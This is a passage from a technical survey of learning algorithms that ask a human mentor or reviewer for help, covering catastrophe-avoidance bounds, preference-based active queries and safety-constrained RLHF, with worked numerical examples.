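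The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. If an adversary picks the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension v, which means that some learner that sees every correct answer makes at most v mistakes on any sequence. Even the class of single cutoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't meet this condition, because an adversary can keep picking inputs close to the cutoff. A finite VC dimension v is enough if the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input and can't give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its normal share (ten times if σ = 0.1).

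The final version of the algorithm, which Plaut and colleagues give in the 2026 paper for two actions, works as follows:

1. The learner replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that closely approximate it, and gives them equal weights.
2. In each round, it draws a proposed action from a weighted vote of the policies.
3. It looks through its stored examples for the nearest input at which the mentor took the proposed action.
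4. If the distance is more than ε, or there is no such example, it asks the mentor, takes the action shown and stores the example.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
6. In every round, it also asks with probability k/T, however familiar the input is, and uses the answer to reduce the weight of each policy that disagreed with the mentor.

The random questions in step 6 make mistakes rare. A learner that saw every answer would make on the order of v ln T mistakes, and one that sees a fraction k/T of the answers makes about T/k times as many. The questions in step 4 limit the harm from each mistake, because the learner acts without asking only when its input is within ε of one at which the mentor took the same action. Each mistake therefore adds at most Lε to the risk, and the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

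In the earlier example, the cutoff for personal information in a reply is an unknown number between 0 and 1, and the mentor either sends or withholds each reply. With L = 1, v = 1, σ = 1 and 100,000 rounds, the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend are k = 5,623 and ε = 0.0032. If the mentor has sent a reply at 0.200, the learner may send one at 0.202 without asking, but it asks about one at 0.250 unless it has a closer example. Ignoring constant factors, the learner asks roughly 5,600 questions at random, 630 about unfamiliar inputs and 170 because of wrong proposals. The bound on the total extra risk is 171 mistakes times 0.0032, or about 0.54.

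A bound of 0.54 on the added chance of disaster gives a designer little reassurance, although the problem has only one feature. It improves in longer runs, but slowly. If n numbers describe each input and D is the largest distance between any two inputs, the final theorem gives, up to constant factors,

extra risk ≤ L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (v ln T + 1/σ)

queries ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (v + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

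When an adversary picks the inputs freely, the 1/σ terms drop out. The extra risk is the mentor's payoff minus the learner's at the same input, summed over all rounds. A bound of the same form holds for the logarithm of the product if every action has at least some fixed chance of avoiding catastrophe. The 2024 preprint of the earlier paper has different exponents because its algorithm uses different settings.

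Dividing the number of queries by T gives the same factor, T^(−1/(2n+2)), as in the risk. The table shows this factor for 100,000 rounds and how much longer the run would have to be to halve it.

| Numbers describing an input, n | Factor at T = 100,000 | Increase in T that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.15 | 64 times |
| 5 | 0.38 | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 0.76 | 4.4 trillion times |

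With five features, the learner asks in about 38% of rounds, ignoring constant factors, and the bound on extra risk is above 1, which makes it uninformative. The exponent is poor because the learner has to cover the whole input space with examples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features, n. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner some examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to get them all by asking.

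### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. The 2026 paper therefore adds reward. It uses a decision process in which some moves are irreversible, the number of states can be infinite and nobody resets the learner. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when each runs for T steps from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

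The algorithm stays the same. The proof splits regret into two parts by considering what the mentor would earn in the states that the learner visits:

- the mentor's reward in its own states, minus the mentor's reward in the learner's states;
- the mentor's reward in the learner's states, minus the learner's reward there.

The second part is small because the learner seldom chooses a different action from the mentor. The first part covers irreversible effects. One wrong action can leave the learner in worse states for the rest of the run, losing up to 1 unit of reward in each remaining round. But a wrong action close to a stored example changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. Added up over all mistakes, these changes give the same small sum that limits the extra risk, and they reduce reward by at most T times that sum.

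The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound on extra risk therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. For example, a catastrophe can be defined as failing to reach a set of states that the mentor would have reached. A learner that avoids all such failures ends up in states about as good as the mentor's.

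Regret is therefore at most on the order of

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (v ln T + 1/σ)

and the bound on queries does not change. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for processes with irreversible moves and infinitely many states. Local generalization has to hold for the effects of actions, but the final theorem does not require it for rewards.

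They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of policies takes too much computation, and the learner must observe the full state and know the policy class.

### Learning more from the mentor than its actions

The learner in this model aims to match its mentor, but Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some minimum probability. An advisor that picks at random among safe actions would qualify. The learner relies on the advisor to avoid unsafe actions and works out for itself which safe action is best.

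The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, the learner lets the advisor act instead. The advisor's choice is evidence about which hypotheses are wrong, and the learner drops those whose probability falls too low.

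Kosoy's learner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so its effective run length is h = 1/(1 − γ). Its regret relative to the best possible policy grows as h^(3/4), and the number of times it defers grows as h^(1/4). For h = 100,000, these powers are about 5,600 and 18. But both bounds also contain the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With only ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about 178,000, more than all the reward available. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions.

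The sanity condition comes from an earlier post by Kosoy, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). It replaced the stronger condition that the advisor's most likely action is always optimal. Kosoy also allows for states in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable, as long as the advisor never leads the learner into them. She calls even this requirement unrealistic for humans, since it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. It therefore does not fit a system meant to prevent catastrophes that people could not prevent themselves.

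*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes much less about the world. Its agent considers a countable list of world models, whose predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. In each round, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It also draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

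The agent is cautious because some of its models predict disaster after something new happens. For an event that has never happened, such as deleting a folder with no backup, the list contains both the true model and a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can separate the two, so the second model never loses weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent considers the second model, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or defers.

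With w for the prior probability of the true model and c for the twin's prior probability relative to it, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the designer needs β = 0.99995 for a 95% guarantee. Nobody has to specify the event in advance, but the list must contain the twin. The mentor may still cause the event, so the designer has to trust the mentor to avoid it.

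In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time. However, the theorems give no time frame for these results, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple classes of models.

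| | Plaut and colleagues, 2026 | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Any policy on a countable list, but must avoid the disaster itself |
| World | Infinitely many states, with transfer between similar ones | Finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions | Any model on a countable list |
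| Reward compared with | The mentor | The best policy | The mentor |
| Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | h^(3/4) | No rate |
| Queries | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | h^(1/4) | Probability goes to zero, with no rate |

### When two situations only look alike

The distance check protects the learner only if nearby inputs call for similar actions. Suppose the assistant tidies folders and describes each one by five numbers: size, age, number of files, time since anyone opened it and share of duplicates. The mentor has deleted an old, unused folder. A second folder differs from it by only 0.01 on these measures, but the mentor would keep this one because it holds the only copy of a set of signed contracts.

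For n = 5 and 100,000 rounds, the recommended ε is about 0.15. The learner proposes deletion, finds the stored example at a distance of 0.01, which is below ε, and deletes the contracts without asking. A random question on this round would not save them, because in the published algorithm the answer changes only the weights and the learner still takes its proposed action. A designer could easily make the learner follow the answer instead, but the contracts would then be safe only if a random question happened to fall on that round. A width trigger has the same weakness, because a familiar combination of features gives a small width, which does not trigger a question.

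In this example, the learner's risk jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, so local generalization can hold only if L is at least 100. The learner does not need to know L, so its behaviour would not change and its log would look normal. But the bound on the extra risk of one mistake, Lε, would be about 15, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To reduce the bound to 0.001, ε would have to be 0.00001, and covering five dimensions at that spacing would take about 10²⁵ examples. If the two folders had identical features, no value of L would work, and the mentor's policy would not be in the class because it depends on something the features leave out.

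Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost the same but the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm. They argue that a better description of the images would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only the distance to its nearest example, not the description itself. The difficulty is then finding a distance measure that reflects what an action would do. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

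If the pessimistic agent's observations include the missing backup, and that fact is decisive in one of its models, the agent can defer even though everything else about the folder is familiar. But almost every action is new in some respect, such as the exact combination of file names. Protecting against more complicated events generally requires a β closer to 1, because their twins start with less weight. A higher β also makes the agent more likely to defer over harmless novelties.

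A designer can also avoid relying on similarity for a few kinds of action. The assistant could archive folders instead of deleting them, or ask before every permanent deletion. If 1% of requests involve permanent deletion, asking each time adds 1,000 questions in 100,000 rounds and 100,000 in ten million. The number grows in proportion to T, as expected from the negative result when answers about one case are not a reliable guide to the next.

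## Asking for comparisons instead of scores

A comparison is usually easier to give than a demonstration, which requires a mentor who knows what to do. A reviewer who couldn't write the best answer to a tax question may still be able to pick the better of two drafts. But the learner gets very little information from a comparison when the two drafts are close in quality.

### What one answer is worth

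In the preference model introduced earlier, the reviewer prefers the first reply with probability μ(r₁ − r₂). A logistic link function μ gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The last column of the table shows how many independent comparisons of the same two replies are needed for the majority to favour the better one with 95% probability.

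| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better reply | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 270 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 27,000 |

For small differences, the reviewer's advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the difference, while the randomness in the answers stays about the same. A difference one tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as many answers to detect. Grading would take fewer answers here. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68 of them, half for each reply, identify the better reply equally reliably when the difference is 0.2.

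These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula implies that reviewers will prefer a worthless reply to a perfect one 27% of the time, and many reviewers are surely more consistent than that. A designer can allow for this by multiplying every difference in the formula by, for example, 10. The reviewer then picks the better reply 88% of the time at a difference of 0.2, and three comparisons are enough. The designer should therefore measure how often reviewers agree before estimating how many questions the assistant will need.

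### Asking only when the best action is in doubt

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, apply the disagreement trigger to comparisons. Their algorithm, AURORA, starts with a class of preference functions. Each function takes a situation and two actions and returns a number between −1 and 1 for how much better the first action is. If actions have rewards, this number is simply the difference between them. A round has four steps:

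1. The learner keeps every function that is close to its own earlier predictions in the rounds with a query. The squared differences may add up to at most C, which is large enough to keep the true function in the set with high probability.
2. It finds the action that each remaining function ranks first. These actions are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, the learner takes it without asking.
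4. Otherwise, it draws two candidates at random and asks the reviewer which is better.

As long as the true function is in the set, the best action is always a candidate. If there is only one candidate, it must be the best action, so rounds without a query add no regret.

The two draws in step 4 are independent, so they can produce the same action twice. With two equally likely candidates, this happens in half the questions. When an action is compared with itself, either answer is equally likely under every function in the class, so a practical version should skip the comparison.

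At first, the learner draws every candidate with equal probability. It also adds up how widely the functions disagreed in each round with a query, and this total overestimates the regret so far. With K actions, once the total reaches √(KT/C), the learner begins to favour actions that look good. If actions have rewards, an action that appears to be g worse than the leader gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the leader gets the rest. With K = 5, γ = 100 and four rivals that each appear 0.2 worse than the leader, each rival gets 4% and the leader 84%.

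Without logarithmic factors, the guarantees are

regret ≤ min{ √(KTC), K²C²E/Δ }

queries ≤ min{ T, K³C³E²/Δ² }

where E is the eluder dimension, as for SAGE. AURORA gets the smaller bound in each pair without having to know Δ.

The gap limits the number of questions because, whenever the learner asks, some function in the set differs from the true one by at least Δ on a pair of actions. Suppose action A is best, but some function in the set ranks B first. The true function puts B at least Δ below A, while the other puts B level with A or above it. The eluder dimension limits the learner to about CE/Δ² comparisons of pairs with this much disagreement. But the learner draws pairs at random and may miss the disputed one, which multiplies the number of questions by up to K².

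For long runs, the proof therefore gives a query bound on the order of K²CE/Δ². The theorem states a larger expression because it also covers shorter runs, where that expression exceeds T and so adds nothing to the limit of one query per round. The assistant's run is one of these shorter runs. With five candidate replies, E = 5, Δ = 0.2, ρ = 58 and δ = 0.05, C is about 3,300 for a linear link, and even the long-run expression is about 10 million.

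Near ties weaken the guarantee further. If T_ε requests have a gap of at most ε, SAGE's query bound grows by T_ε, but AURORA's grows by T_ε²C/K. Even with C = 1 and K = 5, about 700 near ties among the 100,000 requests raise AURORA's bound to one question per request.

AURORA also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A pool of reviewers can break this assumption even if each of them is consistent. Suppose one reviewer ranks the replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If each question goes to one of the three at random, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No set of rewards can produce this pattern, and there is no best reply for the learner to find.

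### How few comparisons could be enough

Sekhari and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. For any gap Δ, there is a problem on which a learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T must eventually ask on the order of

K/Δ²

questions. The proof gives a slightly stronger expression, 0.1(K − 1) ln T/Δ², for large enough T. With K = 5 and T = 100,000, this is about 115 for Δ = 0.2 and 460 for Δ = 0.1.

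First, comparisons cannot be more informative than grades in general. Suppose each reply either succeeds or fails, and its reward is its chance of success. A learner that receives grades can send reply A, then reply B, and record which did better, flipping a coin to break ties. A then wins with probability (r_A − r_B + 1)/2, which is a valid comparison with a linear link. Any method that learns from comparisons can therefore also learn from grades, so the known limits for grades carry over to comparisons.

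The second part considers two problems that differ only in one of the worse replies, which is 2Δ better in the second problem and is therefore the best reply there. A learner that does well on both problems has to tell them apart, and only answers about that reply help. Each answer provides evidence on the order of Δ², so the learner needs about 1/Δ² of them. The same holds for each of the other worse replies.

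The assistant can use shared features to learn about several replies at once, so K is not always the right measure of how many questions it needs. But K unrelated actions can be written as a linear problem with d = K features, so in the worst case a method for linear models must ask on the order of d/Δ² questions, which is 125 for the assistant.

### Using the gap to stop asking

Ji and colleagues remove the dependence on K for linear rewards. Their algorithm, APPO, works with the features of pairs. In each round, the learner

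1. fits the weights under which the answers so far are most probable;
2. draws a reference reply at random from the candidates;
3. estimates each candidate's advantage over the reference, adds the confidence width βw, and selects the candidate with the highest total;
4. sends the selected reply without asking if w ≤ Γ, and otherwise asks the reviewer to compare it with the reference.

Here w is the width without β, computed from the difference between the two replies' features. Ji and colleagues assume that requests come independently from one fixed distribution, while AURORA allows an adversary to choose them.

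Rounds without a query cost nothing, for the same reason as with graded replies. Write D for a reply's true advantage over the reference and U for its optimistic value, the total in step 3. While the true weights are in the confidence set, U is at least D and at most D + 2βw. The selected reply has the highest U, so

D(best) ≤ U(best) ≤ U(selected) ≤ D(selected) + 2βw

In a round without a query, the selected reply is therefore at most 2βΓ worse than the best one. The designer sets this bound below Δ, so the selected reply must be the best one.

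For example, suppose Δ = 0.2 and 2βΓ = 0.18. Reply A has an estimated advantage of 0.30 ± 0.08, and reply B has one of 0.29 ± 0.07. The ranges overlap almost completely, so a disagreement trigger would prompt a query. APPO selects A without a query, because A's upper bound of 0.38 is higher than B's 0.36. If B were the best reply, A would have to be at least 0.2 worse, but B's advantage could exceed A's by at most 0.36 − 0.22 = 0.14, so B cannot be the best.

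Since β grows with √d, Γ has to be on the order of Δ/√d. The determinant argument limits the number of queries to the order of d/Γ², and only those rounds contribute to regret. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the slope of the link, this gives

regret ≤ d²/Δ

queries ≤ d²/Δ²

For the assistant, with d = 5:

| Gap Δ | Queries, d²/Δ² | Regret, d²/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 250 |
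| 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.016 | 97,656 | 1,563 |

The count of 625 is five times the lower limit of 125, and the proofs don't show whether this extra factor of d is necessary. In practice, the constants matter much more than this factor. With the logistic link, features and weights of length at most 1, and δ = 0.05, Ji and colleagues' formulas give β ≈ 79 and a query bound of about 390 million at Δ = 0.2.

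APPO has a clear advantage over AURORA when there are many candidates. If the assistant chooses among 50 drafts instead of five, the factor K³ in AURORA's query bound grows a thousandfold, while APPO's query bound does not change. But APPO needs the gap Δ as an input, and a cautious designer will assume a small one, because overestimating the gap can do more harm than underestimating it. If the designer assumes half the true gap, the query bound rises fourfold. If the designer assumes 0.2 and the true gap is 0.05, the assistant may keep sending a reply that is almost 0.2 worse than the best. It learns nothing from rounds without a query, so it could lose nearly 20,000 over the run.

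APPO's regret bound also counts only the first reply, whereas AURORA's counts both. The reference reply is random, so with five candidates it is wrong four times in five and loses at least 0.16 on average. Showing users both replies every time would therefore add at least 16,000 to the regret over 100,000 requests. The assistant can avoid most of this loss by showing the reference only when it asks for a comparison.

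In the published algorithm, after the trigger fires, the learner redraws the first reply from a separate policy that gradually shifts towards replies with high optimistic values. The proof of the query bound assumes that the compared pair has a width above Γ, but the redrawn pair may not. The steps above avoid this problem because the learner asks about the pair that set off the trigger, and the argument about regret still holds. Ji and colleagues also adapted the method to language-model training, where the proof does not apply.

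### When the gap approaches zero

APPO's query bound grows as the gap Δ shrinks, and for the assistant it reaches the number of requests at Δ = d/√T, or about 0.016. At smaller gaps, the bound allows the learner to ask on every request. With Γ = 0 it does so, and its regret is on the order of d√T, about 1,580, regardless of the gap.

A single difficult request can have this effect. If one request in 100,000 has a gap of 0.01, APPO needs a threshold small enough for that request and applies it to all the others, so the query bound becomes 250,000. AURORA, by contrast, stops asking about each easy request once it has a single candidate for it, although its theorem guarantees little when there are many near ties.

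Ji and colleagues define Δ as the smallest nonzero gap, so two equally good replies do not lower it. But AURORA assumes that the best action is unique. If two actions tie for best, answers may never rule out either one, and the learner may ask every time such a request appears.

The designer can also stop requiring the exact best reply and accept a loss of up to, say, 0.05 in each round without a query. The threshold then has to satisfy 2βΓ ≤ 0.05, whatever the gap is. The loss from those rounds is at most 5,000 over the run, and near ties need no more questions than other requests.

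### Comparing whole trajectories

In a task with several steps, an expert can compare two actions at one step or two complete attempts at the task. Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to the first case by running a separate copy for each of the H steps. The expert compares actions by how well the task would turn out if the learner took each one and the expert then took over. The regret and query bounds become H times larger, and regret is measured against the expert's own policy. The learner can do better than the expert, because an expert who habitually makes a poor move may still recognise a better one when comparing them.

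*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces optimism with random reward models when the learner asks for comparisons of complete attempts. An optimistic learner would have to search for policies with both high reward and high uncertainty. The usual planning methods, which work backwards from the last step, cannot do this because the uncertainty of a whole attempt is not a sum of separate amounts for each step. A randomly drawn reward model assigns a reward to every step, so the learner can plan with it as usual.

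Their main algorithm assumes that both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. In each round, the learner

1. fits the reward weights to the comparisons so far;
2. draws random weights around this estimate, with more variation in directions that the comparisons have covered less, and adds similar noise when it estimates future rewards;
3. plans the best policy for the random weights;
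4. runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, which gives two trajectories;
5. draws many pairs of reward models and computes how much, on average, the two models in a pair disagree about the difference in reward between the trajectories;
6. asks the reviewer to compare the trajectories if this average is above a threshold ε.

If one model scores the first trajectory 0.3 higher than the second and another scores it 0.1 lower, their disagreement is 0.4. If they score it 0.9 and 0.3 higher, the disagreement is 0.6, even though both rank the same trajectory first. The rule therefore behaves like a width trigger. For linear rewards it is one, because the average disagreement is about 1.13σw, where σ is the size of the random variation and w is the width without β for the two trajectories' features. Sampling also works for models with no simple formula for the width.

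Using the previous policy in step 4 also matters, because two trajectories from the latest policy would become more alike as that policy stabilized, and comparing them would provide less information.

Wu and Sun prove that regret is on the order of εT√d plus terms that do not depend on ε, and that the number of queries is on the order of d⁴/ε², apart from factors for the link and the size of the weights. With ε = T^(−x), where x is between 0 and 1/2, and all factors except T left out, the trade-off is:

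| x | Regret, T^(1−x) | Queries, T^(2x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 5,623 | 316 |
| 1/3 | 2,154 | 2,154 |
| 1/2 | 316 | 100,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many questions, as with a fixed budget of grades. The third row has the same T^(2/3) rate as a learner penalized for each grade. Sekhari and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T, because any learner with a regret guarantee of T^(1−x) must ask on the order of T^(2x) questions on some problem.

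Wu and Sun acknowledge that the other factors in the regret bound are far from optimal. The bound contains the term d^(17/2)·H^(11/2), which exceeds 12 trillion for d = 5 and H = 20. For an assistant that edits folders in twenty steps, the theorem is informative only for runs of more than 12 trillion episodes.

Long tasks also make the answers harder to use. If each of twenty steps can earn a reward between 0 and 1, two trajectories can differ by up to 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reviewer picks the better trajectory 99.995% of the time at a difference of 10, so a difference of 20 produces almost the same answers. The bounds account for this through κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link. If H is the largest possible difference in total reward, κ equals 2 + e^H + e^(−H), or about 485 million for H = 20. Scaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 reduces κ to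 about 5. But each step can then contribute at most 0.05, so the reviewer has at most a 51.2% chance of picking the better of two trajectories that differ at only one step.

Wu and Sun's second algorithm handles nonlinear models. It keeps probabilities over possible rewards and possible effects of actions, draws one model of each, and plans as if both were true. It uses the same query trigger as the first algorithm. Its guarantee has the same powers of T but holds on average over problems drawn from a known prior distribution, so it may fail if the designer's prior is badly wrong.

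### Later results

Much of the later work improves other parts of the problem. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also draw random reward weights but leave the planning to any standard reinforcement-learning method that can find a nearly optimal policy, so the effects of actions don't have to be linear. Their regret bound is on the order of √(κd³T), which reduces Wu and Sun's factor of d³ to d^(3/2). For d = 5, that is a drop from 125 to about 11. This version requests a comparison in every round, while a second version collects a batch of trajectory pairs, selects the most informative ones, and sends them out together so that several reviewers can work at the same time.

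In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) draw a random function for the long-term value of each action instead of separate models of rewards and effects. They prove that regret grows as √T for a broad range of function classes, but the learner receives a comparison after every episode. *UBP2* (2026) bounds the regret of each episode by a weighted sum of uncertainty about rewards and uncertainty about the effects of actions. Comparisons address the uncertainty about rewards, while the learner can reduce its uncertainty about effects by acting and observing the results, without taking up the reviewer's time.

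*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) covers how to choose the next pair from a fixed collection. For each pair, the learner computes the range of possible differences in reward and scores the pair by how far that range extends beyond zero on its shorter side. It then asks about the pair with the highest score. A range from −0.2 to 0.25 scores 0.2, while a range from −0.1 to 0.5 scores only 0.1, although it is wider.

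The benefit is largest when only a few pairs are close. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a difference of ε and the others with a difference of 1. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly has a label bound on the order of d/ε², because it keeps asking about pairs whose order is already clear. The new rule's bound is on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, these are 500 and 105 before constants and logarithmic factors. Both bounds are for a learner that does not have to serve users while it collects labels.

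The table compares the methods that have regret bounds in T. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and, for AURORA, the factor C.

| Method | Main assumptions | Regret | Queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | Transitive preferences from a known class; Δ may be unknown | min{√(KT), K²E/Δ} | min{T, K³E²/Δ²} | Search through all remaining functions, often impractical |
| APPO | Linear rewards; known Δ; requests from a fixed distribution | d²/Δ, first reply only | d²/Δ² | Regression and a search over candidate replies |
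| Wu and Sun, linear | Linear rewards and effects of actions | T^(1−x) | T^(2x) | Polynomial time with the Bradley–Terry model |
| Wu and Sun, nonlinear | Known prior over models | T^(1−x), on average | T^(2x) | Sampling from updated probabilities, usually approximate |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, first version | Linear rewards; a reliable planning method | √(κd³T) | T | Depends on the planning method |
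| Feng and Fu | Value functions from a suitable known class | √T | T | Sampling from updated probabilities |

All of these methods allow the learner to perform badly while it learns. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adds a constraint that compares the learner's performance with a known baseline's. It scores each action by the probability that a reviewer would prefer it to the best action, so no score can exceed 50%. This scale makes large losses look small. With the logistic link and rewards between 0 and 1, an action whose reward is 0.2 below the best scores 45%, and an action whose reward is 1 below the best, the largest possible gap, still scores 27%. A designer setting a limit on this scale should therefore convert it into lost reward first.

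## Keeping a safety limit when the only feedback is human judgement

Most guarantees for soft and strict constraints rely on numerical costs, which people can rarely supply. A reviewer may be sure that one reply is more harmful than another, or that a reply goes too far, but unable to say that its harmfulness is 0.37. The designer still wants the most helpful assistant that stays within a limit on harm.

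Developers of language models face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed a version called Safe RLHF, which keeps judgements of helpfulness and harm apart. Evaluators say which of two replies is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether each reply is harmful at all. The learner then looks for a policy that solves

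maximize helpfulness, subject to harmlessness ≥ b

Both quantities are averages over prompts and replies. A higher score here means less harm, so b is a floor. The safety margin is the policy's harmlessness minus b. Because the limit applies only to the average, individual replies can still be harmful when the margin is positive.

### Why comparisons cannot locate the limit

Suppose three replies have harmlessness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the floor is 0.45. All three are acceptable. If every score were 0.5 lower, none would be acceptable, but the differences between the replies would be the same. Comparisons reveal only those differences, so the learner could not distinguish the two cases however many comparisons it collected.

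*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons determine less about the scores when the noise in people's answers varies from reply to reply. They then determine neither the level of the scores nor their scale. Judging single replies against two different thresholds determines both.

When the noise is known, one threshold is enough, and it can be the safety limit itself. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) treats the question "is this harmful?" as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit. With the logistic link, evaluators call a trajectory safe 50% of the time if its safety margin is 0, 60% if it is 0.4, and 73% if it is 1. The learner can therefore convert the share of "safe" answers into a margin. Near the limit, n answers give a standard error of about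 2/√n, so an error of 0.05 takes 1,600 answers.

Unlike SABRE, this learner can tolerate occasional wrong answers, because it uses their frequency. But it needs the correct link function. If lenient evaluators label a trajectory safe 60% of the time when it is exactly on the limit, the learner overestimates the trajectory's margin by 0.4, and asking more of these evaluators doesn't reduce the error.

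### A barrier in front of the limit

The algorithms of Liu, Kline and Wei are primal–dual methods, which adjust a penalty and can produce policies that alternate between safe and unsafe. These algorithms guarantee only that the policies meet the limit on average over training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the learner runs to stay within the limit, including those it runs only to collect answers.

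Their method, ZO-LBPG, uses a log barrier, which Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, had applied to problems with numerical rewards and costs. The learner maximizes

helpfulness + η · Σ ln(margin)

where the sum runs over all the limits and η is a small positive setting. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero. In the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, each limit has the weight η/margin. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at 0.05 and 10 at 0.005, so the push away from the limit grows as the policy gets closer.

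"Zeroth-order" means that the learner estimates the gradient by trying slightly different policies. Each iteration has six steps:

1. The learner runs the current policy many times and asks several evaluators whether each trajectory is within each limit. It converts the answers into an estimate of every margin.
2. It subtracts a confidence width from each estimate. If the true margin is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.22 ± 0.05, it works with 0.17. Too low a value only strengthens the push away from the limit.
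3. It makes many copies of the policy, changes the parameters of each by a small amount in a random direction, and runs every copy once.
4. It asks evaluators to compare each copy's trajectory with one from the current policy, once for helpfulness and once for each kind of harm. Directions that lead to better trajectories count positively towards the gradient, and the others count negatively.
5. It combines the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the cautious margins from step 2 in the weights.
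6. It moves the policy in the resulting direction, but only a short way.

The size of the last step is what keeps the next policy safe. Let a be the cautious margin, u an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and k a bound on how fast that rate itself changes. The policy moves at most

a / (√(ka) + 2u)

With a = 0.2, u = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the first cap limits the step length to about 0.22. The margin can then fall by at most 0.3 × 0.22 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.22², or about 0.08. In general, a step never removes more than half the cautious margin. A second cap keeps the step short enough for the whole barrier objective to increase.

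Chen and colleagues prove that repeated halving cannot bring a margin arbitrarily close to zero. Close to the limits, the push away from them dominates, and the product of the smallest margins stops falling. All margins therefore stay above a fixed floor proportional to η. The changed copies in step 3 differ so little from the current policy that their margins are at least half this floor.

The learner also gives both trajectories in a pair the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions. This removes much of the noise, which the gradient estimate would otherwise magnify. Earlier zeroth-order methods tried a single random direction per iteration. Their gradient estimates were right on average, but any one estimate could be far off, so it could not guarantee that the next step was safe.

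### What the guarantee assumes and costs

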